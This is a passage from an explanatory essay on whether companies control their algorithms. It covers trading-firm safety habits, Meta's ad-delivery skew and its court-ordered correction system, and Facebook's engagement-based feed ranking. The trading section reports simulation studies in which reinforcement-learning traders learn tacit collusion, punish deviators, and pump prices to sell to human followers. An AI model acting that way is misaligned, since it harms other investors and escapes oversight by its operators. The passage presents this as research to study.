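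The flash crash fits this description well. But the theory is hard to refute, because after almost any accident an investigator can find some interaction that nobody expected. Perrow applied it more carefully, and refused to count the 2008 financial crisis as a normal accident because he blamed it on wrongdoing by financiers. Knight Capital's loss is also a doubtful example, since a simple check on outgoing orders could have stopped it.

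A rival group of researchers studied "high-reliability organizations", which do dangerous work for long periods with few serious accidents. Their examples include aircraft carriers and air traffic control. The organizational researchers Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe described five habits that such organizations share:

- They look hard for small failures and report them.
- They distrust simple explanations of what went wrong.
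- They pay close attention to day-to-day operations.
- They prepare to recover from trouble as well as to prevent it.
- In an emergency, they let the people with the most relevant expertise decide, whatever their rank.

The two schools disagree less than they seem to. Perrow's followers accept that good management makes accidents rarer, and a long safe record can't prove that an accident will never happen. It is harder to say whether a business can maintain the five habits, because most of the organizations studied were public bodies with few competitors and no shareholders asking for higher profits.

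### When a careful firm makes a crash worse

Min and Borch looked for these habits in algorithmic trading. Between 2017 and 2020 they and their colleagues interviewed 189 people at 141 institutions. They also did fieldwork at Tyler Capital, a London firm of about 50 people that trades mainly futures on CME and has relied entirely on machine learning since 2014. They held 23 interviews with 18 people there, visited three times and read internal incident reports.

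In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both undersea cables that the firm used to monitor its system in the United States, the main one and a spare laid well away from it. The trading server was near the exchange and kept working, so the firm was losing no money. Staff learned from an automatic alert that they could no longer monitor trading closely. The head of trading tried a slower manual tool from the exchange, judged it inadequate, and used the kill switch, which cancels a firm's outstanding orders. Normal monitoring returned about 12 hours later, and staff then checked every order and reviewed their own response.

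Many firms use a kill switch when they are losing too much money. Tyler Capital used one because it could no longer observe its system well, even though stopping meant giving up possible profit. The decision took nearly 30 minutes. Tyler would presumably have responded faster to a fault that was losing money, but Knight's entire failure lasted only 45 minutes.

The firm tested itself again in 2018 by hiring a law firm to help stage a simulated disaster. In the simulation, several trading strategies combined to cause a market panic while monitoring was faulty, and the lawyers then questioned staff as a regulator might. Engineers had to loosen some of the system's controls to make the disaster possible. This is encouraging evidence about one firm, though Min and Borch acknowledge that it had probably gone further than most. The firm also let them use its name, and they suspect it hoped to set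 an example for the industry.

Habits that protect one firm can hurt the market as a whole. During the 2010 flash crash, a firm that stopped trading because its data looked wrong was being prudent, but when many firms stopped at once, they took away the buyers the market needed.

Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price falls to a set level, can do the same. In a hypothetical example, a share trades at $100 and five firms have stop-loss orders at $99, $97, $95, $93 and $91. Each sale pushes the price down by $2. A chance dip to $99 triggers the first order, which lowers the price to $97 and triggers the next, and so on until the price reaches $89. With only one such firm, the price would have stopped at $97. None of the five could have predicted this, because stop-loss orders stay hidden until something triggers them.

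Min and Borch base this argument on the flash crash and earlier research, not on Tyler Capital, whose withdrawal did no visible harm. How much the argument explains about the 2010 crash depends partly on the dispute over late data. But the effect doesn't depend on late data alone, because the official investigators also found that firms' ordinary risk controls led them to reduce or halt trading as prices fell.

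A kill switch lets a firm limit its own exposure but gives it very little control over a market crash. Keeping some firms in the market during a crisis might help, but they would have to accept losses that a careful risk manager would avoid. Min and Borch found that firms that agree to quote prices regularly faced lenient rules about staying in the market. At the London Stock Exchange, such firms had to be present in derivatives markets for only half of a normal trading day.

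### Algorithms that learn not to compete

The algorithms in the flash crash mostly followed rules that people had written. Newer ones can learn their own rules through reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and gradually favours the profitable ones. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) tested what happens when several such algorithms learn in the same market.

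Researchers simulated a market with a new asset in every round. A few learning traders know what the asset is worth, others trade at random, and a third group responds to the price without following news about the asset. A market maker sees the combined orders of the learning and random traders and sets the price. The learning traders can't communicate, and nobody programs them to cooperate.

These traders have an incentive to hold back, because buying an underpriced asset raises its price. Suppose that in a much simpler market than theirs, a share is worth $112, its price starts at $100, and every 1,000 shares that anyone buys raise the price for everyone by $1.

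| Lots bought by A and B | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | $108 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| 3 and 3 | $106 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| 4 and 3 | $107 | $20,000 | $15,000 |

The competitive result is for each trader to buy four lots, since neither can then gain by changing its order alone. Both earn more if each buys three, but either could then gain by buying a fourth. Buying three also leaves the price further from the asset's true value, so other investors learn less from the price.

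Dou and colleagues' traders use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table with an estimate of how much every action is worth in every situation. After each round it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + ρ × best estimate for the next situation)

Here α sets the weight on the latest experience, and ρ sets the weight on future profit. The trader usually picks the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries one at random, less often over time.

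In simulations across a wide range of settings, Dou and colleagues found that the traders earned more than they would have by competing. This happened in one of two ways, depending on how much random trading there was.

When there is little random trading and many investors ignore the news, the last price shows fairly reliably whether someone traded aggressively. In the example above, a price of $107 would reveal the extra lot. The traders learned to hold back after moderate price moves and to trade aggressively after large ones, which in effect punishes any trader that stops holding back.

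With a lot of random trading, the price is too noisy for that, but a flaw in how the traders learn can still make them hold back. Suppose aggressive trading earns 10 on average, cautious trading earns 8, and a trader's estimates start out correct. If α is 0.1 and we ignore future profit, an unlucky loss of 40 cuts the aggressive estimate from 10 to 5. The trader then switches to caution and rarely tries aggression again, so the mistake persists. A lucky gain of 60 would raise the estimate to 15, but the trader would keep trading aggressively and the estimate would drift back towards 10. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck. If every trader makes this mistake, they all profit from it.

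Both kinds of collusion made the simulated market less liquid and its prices less accurate. More random trading weakens collusion based on punishment but strengthens collusion that comes from biased learning, so a remedy for one could encourage the other.

"Collusion" may be the wrong word. Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues themselves deny that there is any agreement or intent. He has a point about the word, and they accept that some earlier researchers would not apply it to the version caused by biased learning. But other investors still get worse prices, whatever the behavior is called.

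The bigger doubt is whether this happens outside simulations. Real trading firms use varied and often more advanced methods, and they don't know exactly what an asset is worth. Goldstein (2026) acknowledges that a lack of data makes it hard to study the question in real markets. Research on algorithms that price goods gives some idea of how long such learning might take and how reliable it is. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) simulated two competing sellers with a more modern learning method. Their algorithms could reach high prices within 50,000 rounds, which is about five weeks at one price change a minute but 137 years at one a day. In 36 percent of the simulations, the algorithms also learned to punish a one-round price cut enough to make it unprofitable.

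More capable trading algorithms may behave worse. In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) simulates algorithms that plan ahead in a market where some investors chase rising prices. Without communicating, the algorithms learned to push prices up together and then sell to the investors who had followed them. They could also do the reverse with falling prices.

A company whose algorithm did this would have little reason to investigate, because it asked for profit and got it. If it did investigate, its staff would find no messages to competitors and no instruction to cooperate. They would have to work out why the algorithm traded so cautiously, and caution also has innocent explanations, such as avoiding risk or keeping trading costs down.

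A firm will struggle to control how its algorithm reacts to others when nobody at the firm can explain the algorithm's decisions. In a separate 2022 interview study of automated trading, Borch found that users of some machine-learning systems lacked insight into how and why the systems reached their decisions. With older algorithms, a person had written the trading rule and could usually say what it was for. A machine-learned rule may have no such explanation. Without one, it is harder to judge whether the rule will still work when the market changes, and a firm can see every order its system sends without knowing whether the system is competing. Most trading algorithms in Min and Borch's research still followed rules written by people, so this problem was not yet typical of the industry.

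## Do advertising platforms control who sees an ad?

When researchers aimed job and housing ads at the same audience on Facebook, the platform showed the job ads unevenly by sex and race and the housing ads unevenly by race. This happened even though an advertising platform should have a much better chance than Knight or Citigroup of getting the outcome it wants. A trading firm controls only its own orders, while an advertising platform sets the rules of the auction, predicts how each user will react to each ad, and often places the bids as well.

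### How equal targeting leads to unequal delivery

An advertiser on Facebook or Instagram chooses an audience, a budget and an objective such as clicks. As in the basic ad auction, Meta multiplies the bid by the predicted chance that the user will act, but it also adds a score for the quality of the ad's text and image. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

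total value = (advertiser's bid × estimated action rate) + ad quality score

Most advertisers set only a budget and let Meta's software choose the bid for each user. They never see those bids or the other two terms in Meta's auction formula.

Suppose a landlord aims an apartment ad at 1,000 men and 1,000 women and bids $5 a click. The quality score is worth $0.02, and Meta predicts that 2 percent of the men and 1 percent of the women will click.

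Each man: ($5 × 0.02) + $0.02 = $0.12

Each woman: ($5 × 0.01) + $0.02 = $0.07

If the best rival ad's total value is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $0.20, the landlord wins 60 percent of the auctions for men and 35 percent of those for women. The ad reaches 600 men and 350 women, so its audience is 63 percent male. If rivals compete harder for women, raising the top of the range for women to $0.28, the ad reaches only 250 women and its audience is 71 percent male.

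An auction can also exaggerate a small difference, because the winner takes the whole slot. If the best rival ad were always worth exactly $0.10, the landlord's ad would reach every man and no women, even though women were half as likely as men to click on it.

Much of this is harmless. Few people mind if cosmetics ads go mostly to people who buy cosmetics. But someone who clicks on scam ads is likely to see more of them for the same reason. Ads for housing, jobs and credit are different because US law prohibits discrimination in them.

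### The first demonstration

In 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused Facebook of enabling housing discrimination. Facebook answered that the department had "no evidence" that its ad delivery system contributed. Earlier studies had found that Facebook and Google delivered ads unevenly, but they could not rule out other causes, such as rival advertisers paying more to reach women.

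In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) removed those other causes. They ran their job ads at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy, and changed only the content and the link. Every ad faced the same competitors for the same people, so any difference in who saw two ads had to come from how Facebook treated their content.

Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw an ad, but not their race. To measure race, the researchers used North Carolina's public voter records to build an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They could then infer viewers' probable race from Facebook's report of where people saw the ad. They ran each housing ad test twice, swapping the two groups' regions the second time, so that local tastes in housing couldn't explain the result.

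In the most skewed cases, the audience for lumber job ads was 90 percent male and 72 percent white, the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85 percent female, and the audience for taxi job ads was 75 percent Black. Audiences for housing ads ranged from about 51 to more than 72 percent Black, with little difference by sex. These figures come from a small set of ads, and Ali and colleagues don't claim to know who sees job or housing ads in general.

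They also looked for the cause and found that budget alone had an effect. The same ad's audience was over 55 percent male on a very small budget and under 45 percent male on a large one, which fits the idea that women cost more to reach. But the image mattered most. When the researchers swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad halfway through one test, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour, although both clicked as often as before.

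In one test, researchers made stereotypically male and female images 98 percent transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Among all US users, the audience was roughly 60 percent men for the "male" squares and roughly 45 percent men for the "female" ones. Since people could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, Facebook's software was evidently classifying the images and predicting who would like them before anyone had responded.

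Facebook could therefore have seen the skew by sex in its own reports at any time. Skew by race was harder to see because the company didn't record users' race, though statisticians already had a standard way to estimate it from surnames and addresses.

### Did the skew reflect qualifications?

Facebook could still argue that a mostly male audience for a lumber ad only reflected who could do the work, since US employment law lets an employer prefer people with qualifications that a job really requires.

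*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) tested this by pairing jobs that need similar qualifications but employ different proportions of women. Delivering pizza for Domino's takes about the same skills as delivering groceries for Instacart, but 98 percent of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were software jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealer and a jeweller. The researchers ran ads for each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn.

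On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a statistically significant gender skew in the same direction as the existing workforce. For example, more men saw the Domino's ad and more women saw the Instacart ad. Differences in qualifications can't explain these skews. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons showed no significant skew, and the ninth was barely significant.

The LinkedIn result suggests that a large platform can deliver job ads without this bias, but the study could have missed a moderate skew. Each LinkedIn ad reached only a few hundred people, and the study inferred their likely sex from their location, which LinkedIn hid for about a third or more of them.

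The researchers had asked both platforms to find people likely to apply, so Facebook might have blamed the advertiser's choice of objective. They reran the Facebook ads with the objective of reaching as many people as possible. The gaps narrowed, but at least two of the three runs for each pair still showed a significant skew.

### A control system for housing ads

The Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads in June 2022 and settled at the same time, according to the department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. Meta paid $115,054, the largest penalty the Fair Housing Act allowed but a trivial sum for a company of its size. The more burdensome term required Meta to build a system that would bring an ad's actual audience closer to the audience the advertiser had made eligible. Meta denied any wrongdoing in the department's *Settlement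 Agreement* (2022).

Meta called the result the Variance Reduction System, or VRS. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, who built it at Meta, describe how it works:

1. It measures the eligible audience: the people who fit the advertiser's criteria and have recently seen ads on Meta's platforms. People who see more ads count for more.
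2. It takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postal codes, using census statistics. It adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.
3. As the ad runs, it compares each group's share of the ad's views with that group's share of the eligible audience.
4. For each new user, a controller decides whether showing the ad to this person would probably narrow the gap. If so, it raises the bid. If not, it leaves the bid alone or lowers it.
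5. It measures the audience again after a batch of views, and repeats.

The gap in step 3 is what Meta calls variance:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |share of eligible audience − share of actual audience|

The landlord's eligible audience was half male, but the first version of the auction delivered an audience that was 63 percent male. The variance between the two audiences is ½ × (0.13 + 0.13), or 13 percent, so 13 percent of the views would have to move from men to women for them to match.

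VRS closes the gap by multiplying the bid. Doubling the landlord's bid for women would raise the ad's total value for each woman to ($10 × 0.01) + $0.02, or $0.12, the same as for each man. In practice, the multiplier is fixed and less precise. Meta's engineers set the multiplier that raises bids so that it would lift an ad to the top of the auction about 40 percent of the time.

The controller that makes this choice receives a numerical summary of the user's activity and the direction of the current gap, but not the user's sex or race. It learned through reinforcement learning which summaries tend to belong to the group that the ad is underreaching. Sex and race have separate controllers, and VRS raises a bid only if both controllers select the increase.

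In control theory terms, Meta began properly measuring an output and added an input that acts on it. It didn't need to understand why the prediction models favoured one group, just as a thermostat can keep a room warm when nobody knows where the draught is.

### Did it work?

Meta's engineers first tried VRS in a simulation of the ad auction, then in a two-week A/B test. They counted the housing ads whose variance was above 10 percent. In the simulation, the stronger version of VRS cut that number by 92 percent for sex and 68 percent for estimated race. In the A/B test, the cuts were 76 and 54 percent. Timmaraju and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra components a live system needs and to a simulator that didn't fully imitate real auctions. So Meta overestimated the effect of a change to its own auction, even when using its own logs. But it learned this from the A/B test before relying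 on the forecast.

The U.S. Department of Justice and Meta agreed on targets in January 2023. Court oversight was to last until June 27, 2026, according to the department's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and the department accepted, checked the results every four months. The table covers housing ads with more than 1,000 views. Its first set of results comes from the March 2024 edition of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*, and its second from the October 2024 edition.

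| Share of ads with | Target | Sept–Dec 2023 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 91.7% | 94.8% | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 84.5% | 86.9% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race of 10% or less | 81.0% | 82.3% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race of 5% or less | 61.0% | 63.4% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, at first narrowly for race and later by a wider margin. Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but this offers limited reassurance because Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse tested Meta's method of calculation on artificial data, but it ran no ads of its own and received no information about cost.

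The review uncovered one fault. Meta measures an eligible audience by drawing a sample of users, normally 6,000. While examining the results of Guidehouse's tests, Meta found that its sampling software often returned too few users. In data from late 2023, about 10 percent of samples contained less than three quarters of the users requested. Meta had designed the software to raise an alert if that happened more than 1 percent of the time, which suggests that the alert was missing or ineffective. Guidehouse calculated that the fault was too small to have changed whether Meta met its targets. Even so, Meta was using faulty software to prove its compliance while under court supervision, and it found the fault because an outside reviewer was asking questions.

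Imana and colleagues then tested VRS without Meta's help by running 36 pairs of identical ads, with VRS on for one ad in each pair. They turned it on by labelling non-housing ads as housing, because Meta may reject housing ads that lack the label. Without VRS, variance by race was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs used to measure it. With VRS, it was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. Variance by sex was mostly small even without VRS.

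Outsiders can't see the eligible audience Meta uses as its baseline, so the researchers estimated it from the average delivery of the ads that had VRS on. This weakens the test, because those ads were bound to look fairly close to their own average. The results are good evidence that VRS pulls very different ads towards the same mix of people, but weaker evidence that this mix matches the eligible audience. Together with Meta's A/B test, they leave little doubt that VRS changes delivery in the intended direction.

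### What it did not fix

VRS made ads more expensive. In the same 36 pairs, the ads with VRS reached about 10 percent fewer people on average, and reaching 1,000 people cost about 12 percent more. If Meta doubles the landlord's bid for women, for example, the same budget runs out sooner. The advertiser pays for the correction but doesn't find out how much, because Meta doesn't report the adjustments.

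Some of the new equality also came from showing an ad to fewer people. In four of six tests of a hair-product ad that Facebook normally showed mostly to Black women, VRS reduced the number of people reached in both groups being compared. Upturn's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025) makes the same objection to the settlement itself, because Meta can comply by "leveling down", or reducing access for the better-served group without improving it for the other.

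Variance is a proxy for fair access to housing, and a company can improve it without improving access. The settlement counts views rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a perfect score for sex. The settlement also gives every ad above the minimum size the same weight. Imana and colleagues used data on some 33,000 political ads to estimate the possible effect. If Meta left the largest 19 percent of ads uncorrected, as the 10 percent target for race would allow, those ads could account for 79 percent of all views. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but a target that permits it is a poor one. Guidehouse could have checked by comparing the sizes of the ads that passed and failed.

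Splitting the budget by group may have been a better correction than VRS. The researchers divided $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in each group than VRS did for the same money. The researchers don't present it as a finished solution, since equal budgets don't guarantee equal views and the method gets awkward with many overlapping groups. Housing advertisers can't use it themselves, because Meta no longer lets them target by sex. That rule prevents landlords from excluding women, but also from correcting an ad that Meta is showing mostly to men.

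Advertisers outside the restricted categories have more freedom. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency whose Google Search ads offered help to people starting businesses. The agency wanted to reach men and women equally, but Google showed the ads more to users it had labelled male. Splitting the budget between men and women would have left out everyone whose sex Google couldn't infer, and Google has no option for targeting that group. The researchers designed a split that included them. It reduced the skew, and its cost fell between the costs of ignoring sex and targeting every group separately. The agency needed two academics and months of data to regain some control over its ads.

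The clearest limit of VRS is where Meta applied it. The settlement covers only housing, but Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label, with three different audiences:

| Label on the ad | Black share of viewers |
|---|---|
| None (VRS off) | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

Meta's correction was strong when the ad had the label with legal targets and weak when the same ad had labels without them. This is only one ad, and Meta may have had technical reasons to allow more variance for jobs, but the housing result shows that it could have done more.

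The timing supports the same conclusion. Nearly four years passed between the first demonstration of skew and the agreement on targets, but only about six months passed between the settlement and a working system. Meta had probably started work before the settlement, since it published its method for estimating race in November 2021 and such a system takes considerable work to build. Before the system existed, Meta had no tool for steering delivery by race, but it was always able to build one, and legal pressure made it more willing to do so.

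### Where the data goes

VRS corrects who sees an ad without changing the data used to make the predictions. In 2021, privacy engineers on Facebook's ads team warned in an internal memo that they lacked "an adequate level of control and explainability over how our systems use data". They wrote that the company therefore couldn't confidently promise not to use a certain kind of data for a certain purpose. Facebook had let data flow freely between its systems for years, and the engineers compared regaining control of it to pouring a bottle of ink into a lake and then trying to get the ink back.

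The news site Motherboard published the memo in April 2022. Facebook replied that the memo did not describe its extensive processes for complying with privacy law, so it was not proof of a violation. That is a reasonable answer to a legal accusation, but it did not contradict the engineers' claim about the software. The engineers, however, were arguing for investment in new systems, which gave them a reason to stress the flaws in the old ones.

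Meta has since built tools to trace and restrict data. In 2024 its engineers described Policy Zones, which attaches rules to data and checks them when a program tries to use the data or pass it on. In 2025 they described software that examines code and running programs to map where data goes. In their example, Meta wants to keep the religion that a user enters on Facebook's dating service out of unrelated systems. Advertisers and outside researchers can't check these descriptions.

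Even perfect tracing would leave part of the problem unsolved, because a prediction model can still infer a sensitive trait from other data after the field for it is removed. VRS's controller works without receiving anyone's sex or race, so the record of a person's activity must contain enough clues to both. To find out whether an ad system treats groups differently, a company has to measure the results, which for race means estimating a trait it has chosen not to record.

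### Handing over the rest of the campaign

Advertisers are also giving up their remaining choices. Bidding on Meta is already largely automatic, and the company offers Advantage+ tools that set up campaigns and divide budgets for advertisers. In May 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he wanted a business to be able to state its objective, connect a bank account and have Meta make the ads, find the audience and measure the results. Most campaigns did not run this way at the time.

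In 2019, advertisers supplied the picture and Facebook's software predicted whom it would appeal to. If the platform also makes the picture, it can test many versions and keep whichever gets the most clicks, and that version may appeal mainly to one group. An employer who never chose an image or an audience would have little reason to suspect a skew in who saw the ad. Only Meta would have enough information to find the skew, and the settlement does not require it to look outside housing ads.

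## What happened when Facebook changed what its feed rewarded?

In January 2018, Facebook (now Meta) changed the objective of its main feed. Its product managers had been working to help people find relevant posts, and their new goal was to increase "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. The company measured MSI with a points system in which a comment of a few words counted as much as 30 likes. Within a year, Facebook's own researchers were warning that the feed rewarded outrage.

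Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied and disclosed to the SEC and Congress in 2021. The documents are unusually candid. But a former member of Facebook's integrity staff, who work against harmful content, told Newton in *The Facebook Papers' missing piece* that most are posts and comment threads from an internal message board where anyone could write about anything, sometimes without knowing much about it. A worried post by one employee doesn't show that the worry was correct, or that anyone in charge read it.

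### Two reasons for the change

Mark Zuckerberg said publicly that the change was for users' well-being. Research suggested that passively watching videos was less good for people than interacting with friends and family. He described the change as a sacrifice and predicted that people would spend less time on Facebook.

In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a Wall Street Journal article based on the documents, Hagey and Horwitz found a second reason for the change, one the company publicized less. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and people had been writing fewer original posts for years. Staff feared that users might eventually leave. The staff suspected that professional video was crowding out posts from friends, but a data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined".

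These reasons are compatible, since people may well abandon an app that makes them feel worse. But a company would use different numbers to check well-being than to check comments, and Facebook used one number for both.

### Thirty points for a comment

Facebook settled on the new objective in November 2017 and had a formula by December 21. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a CNN report by Metz, describes how staff chose the formula's point values in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful. They also studied experiments in which some posts got a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how much more people would post afterwards. The points therefore reflected both what people valued and what kept them posting.

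A like was worth 1 point, and an emoji reaction or a reshare with no text added was worth 5. A "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30, and a comment needed about five different words to count as significant. Facebook then adjusted for how close the two people were, multiplying the points by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

Suppose that a wedding photo gets 200 likes from friends, and a post calling the local mayor a crook gets seven angry comments from friends. If friends' interactions count in full:

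Photo: 200 × 1 = 200 points

Insult: 7 × 30 = 210 points

If the angry comments came from strangers, each would be worth 9 points, and the insult would need 23 of them to win. The formula considered who commented and how long the comment was, but not its content. "I am so happy for you both" and "You are a liar and a fool" earned the same 30 points. The Washington Post article *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that even a comment of a single full stop counted for 15 likes until September 2020.

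Facebook judged the feed's success by the points and ranked posts by the interactions it expected them to produce. The surveys had already shown weaknesses in this measure. People cared more about who interacted with them than about how, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. Yet a reshare with a few words added earned the full 30 points. Jenna Burrell, of the research group Data & Society, pointed out that the document describing the surveys doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments.

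Facebook says it did substantial research and tested three strengths of the formula on some of its users before launch. But such an A/B test would have been unlikely to reveal the main problem, because publishers and politicians write the same posts for both groups of users. They had little reason to change what they wrote until the new ranking reached their whole audience.

### What the researchers found

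The change worked by the company's main measures. Comments kept falling, but more slowly, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends and relatives more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. But in repeated surveys by data scientists in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the most divisive posts were doing best. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people" were guilty of saying. It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed for publishing it. He wrote that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform".

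Peretti had a grievance, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year. But a Facebook researcher checked the claim that November and found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they drew more negative comments. The researcher then looked at 13 other popular publishers and sites and found that the problem extended far beyond BuzzFeed.

The definition of meaningful social interactions (MSI) helps explain why arguments did so well. According to Just Security's summary of Haugen's complaints to the SEC, MSI covered interactions between two users, including one person's reply to another's comment on a public post. An argument between two strangers under a news story therefore counted as MSI.

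In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported what political parties in Europe had told the company. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative because of the new ranking. Parties in Spain said harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook.

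Outside data only partly support the Polish complaint, and politicians have an obvious reason to blame someone else for their own attacks. Stars and Stripes (2021), reprinting a Washington Post article, describes an analysis of the parties' public posts by the Polish analytics firm Sotrender. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to get many shares. But the main opposition party, Civic Platform, appeared to turn more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, and much of the fighting happened elsewhere. There is good evidence that the ranking rewarded negative posts, but weaker evidence about how far parties changed their behaviour in response.

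Even so, the Facebook evidence fits the strict version of Goodhart's law more closely than the studies of engagement on X did. Publishers and political parties said they changed what they wrote to get comments and shares, which made those counts a worse guide to whether an interaction was meaningful.

### Scoring a post by its later reshares

Staff soon focused on one part of the formula, "downstream MSI". Most of the ranking's predictions concern what the user looking at the feed will do, but downstream MSI predicted what other people would do if the post spread through a chain of reshares.

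In an invented example, Facebook expects a cousin's recipe to earn 3 points from a user and nothing afterwards. It expects a rumour about a vaccine to earn only 1 point from her, but there is a 5 percent chance that she will reshare it, which would earn another 100 points from other people.

Recipe: 3 + 0 = 3

Rumour: 1 + (0.05 × 100) = 6

Her feed shows the rumour above the recipe, even though the rumour interests her less. In effect, the feed shows it to her because she might pass it on.

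Facebook's researchers had found that misinformation, toxic posts and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". In early tests, reducing the downstream part for civic and health posts cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the change to other kinds of post.

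According to her memo from that April, Zuckerberg did not think the company "could go broad" with the change. He was open to testing it, but she wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The memo is one manager's account of a meeting, and Zuckerberg may have sincerely believed that more interaction was good for people. But the condition was a poor test of this fix, because MSI counts reshares and the comments they attract. A change that slowed chains of reshares would tend to lower MSI even if it left everyone better off.

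Facebook also had a practical reason to extend the change beyond civic and health posts. Its software had to recognize those posts, and it missed many of them in "At-Risk Countries", where staff worried about violence. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal Facebook document, sets out a one-month test in most of the highest-priority countries. Three percent of users would get one of three changes, and another 1 percent would serve as a comparison group. The changes were to slow posts that were moving quickly down a chain, to demote reshares of reshares, and to remove downstream scoring from every post. None of them required software to interpret what a post meant. An employee commented that demoting reshares of reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia.

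According to Just Security, Haugen's complaint also cites a projection by Facebook's staff that removing the MSI model would cut misinformation by 30 to 50 percent. In August 2021, more than a year after Stepanov's memo, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

### Half of a billion

Facebook's other defence was demotion, in which the company could halve a post's score if its software classified the post as probably harmful. The average post scored a few hundred, so this usually worked. For example, if the competing posts in a feed score 300, halving a post's score from 400 to 200 puts it below all of them.

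In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. A few posts scored as much as a billion, and Facebook would have had to halve such a score 22 times to bring it below a competing post's score of 300. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

As at Knight Capital, anyone shown the numbers could have understood the fault. Some staff set boosts to promote what the company wanted more of, and others set demotions to limit harm, but apparently nobody had checked how well a fixed demotion worked on a post with a very large boost. One boost, the weight on live video, could reach 600, and Facebook capped it at 60 only after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Only a few posts had extreme scores, but they were the ones the ranking favoured most, so demotions had the least effect on the posts where Facebook most needed them.

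The documents don't show how long the fault had lasted before 2019. To find it, staff had to check both whether the software had applied demotions and whether demoted posts lost viewers. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published 37 of the internal documents on Gizmodo and described one from 2020 as explaining "relatively new" ways to measure how well demotions worked. Despite better measurement, a different fault disrupted demotions again in 2021 and 2022.

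### Setting anger to zero

Facebook's reduction of the weight its feed gave to angry reactions is the clearest example of successful steering, but also one of the slowest. In late 2017 an employee asked colleagues whether making emoji reactions worth five likes would fill the feed with controversy. In the employee's example, according to a news report carried by Canal Meio, a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, while one about a political fight would get angry faces and perhaps five times the distribution. Colleagues replied that it was possible. It took almost three years for the weight on angry reactions to reach zero.

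| Date | Weight of an angry reaction, in likes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | 5 | An employee warns about controversial posts |
| 2018 | 4 | Facebook lowers the weight of all reactions equally |
| 2019 | 4 | Staff link angry reactions to misinformation and toxic posts, but the company keeps all reactions equal |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | Facebook again lowers all reactions equally |
| September 2020 | 0 | Facebook stops counting anger but still counts the other reactions |

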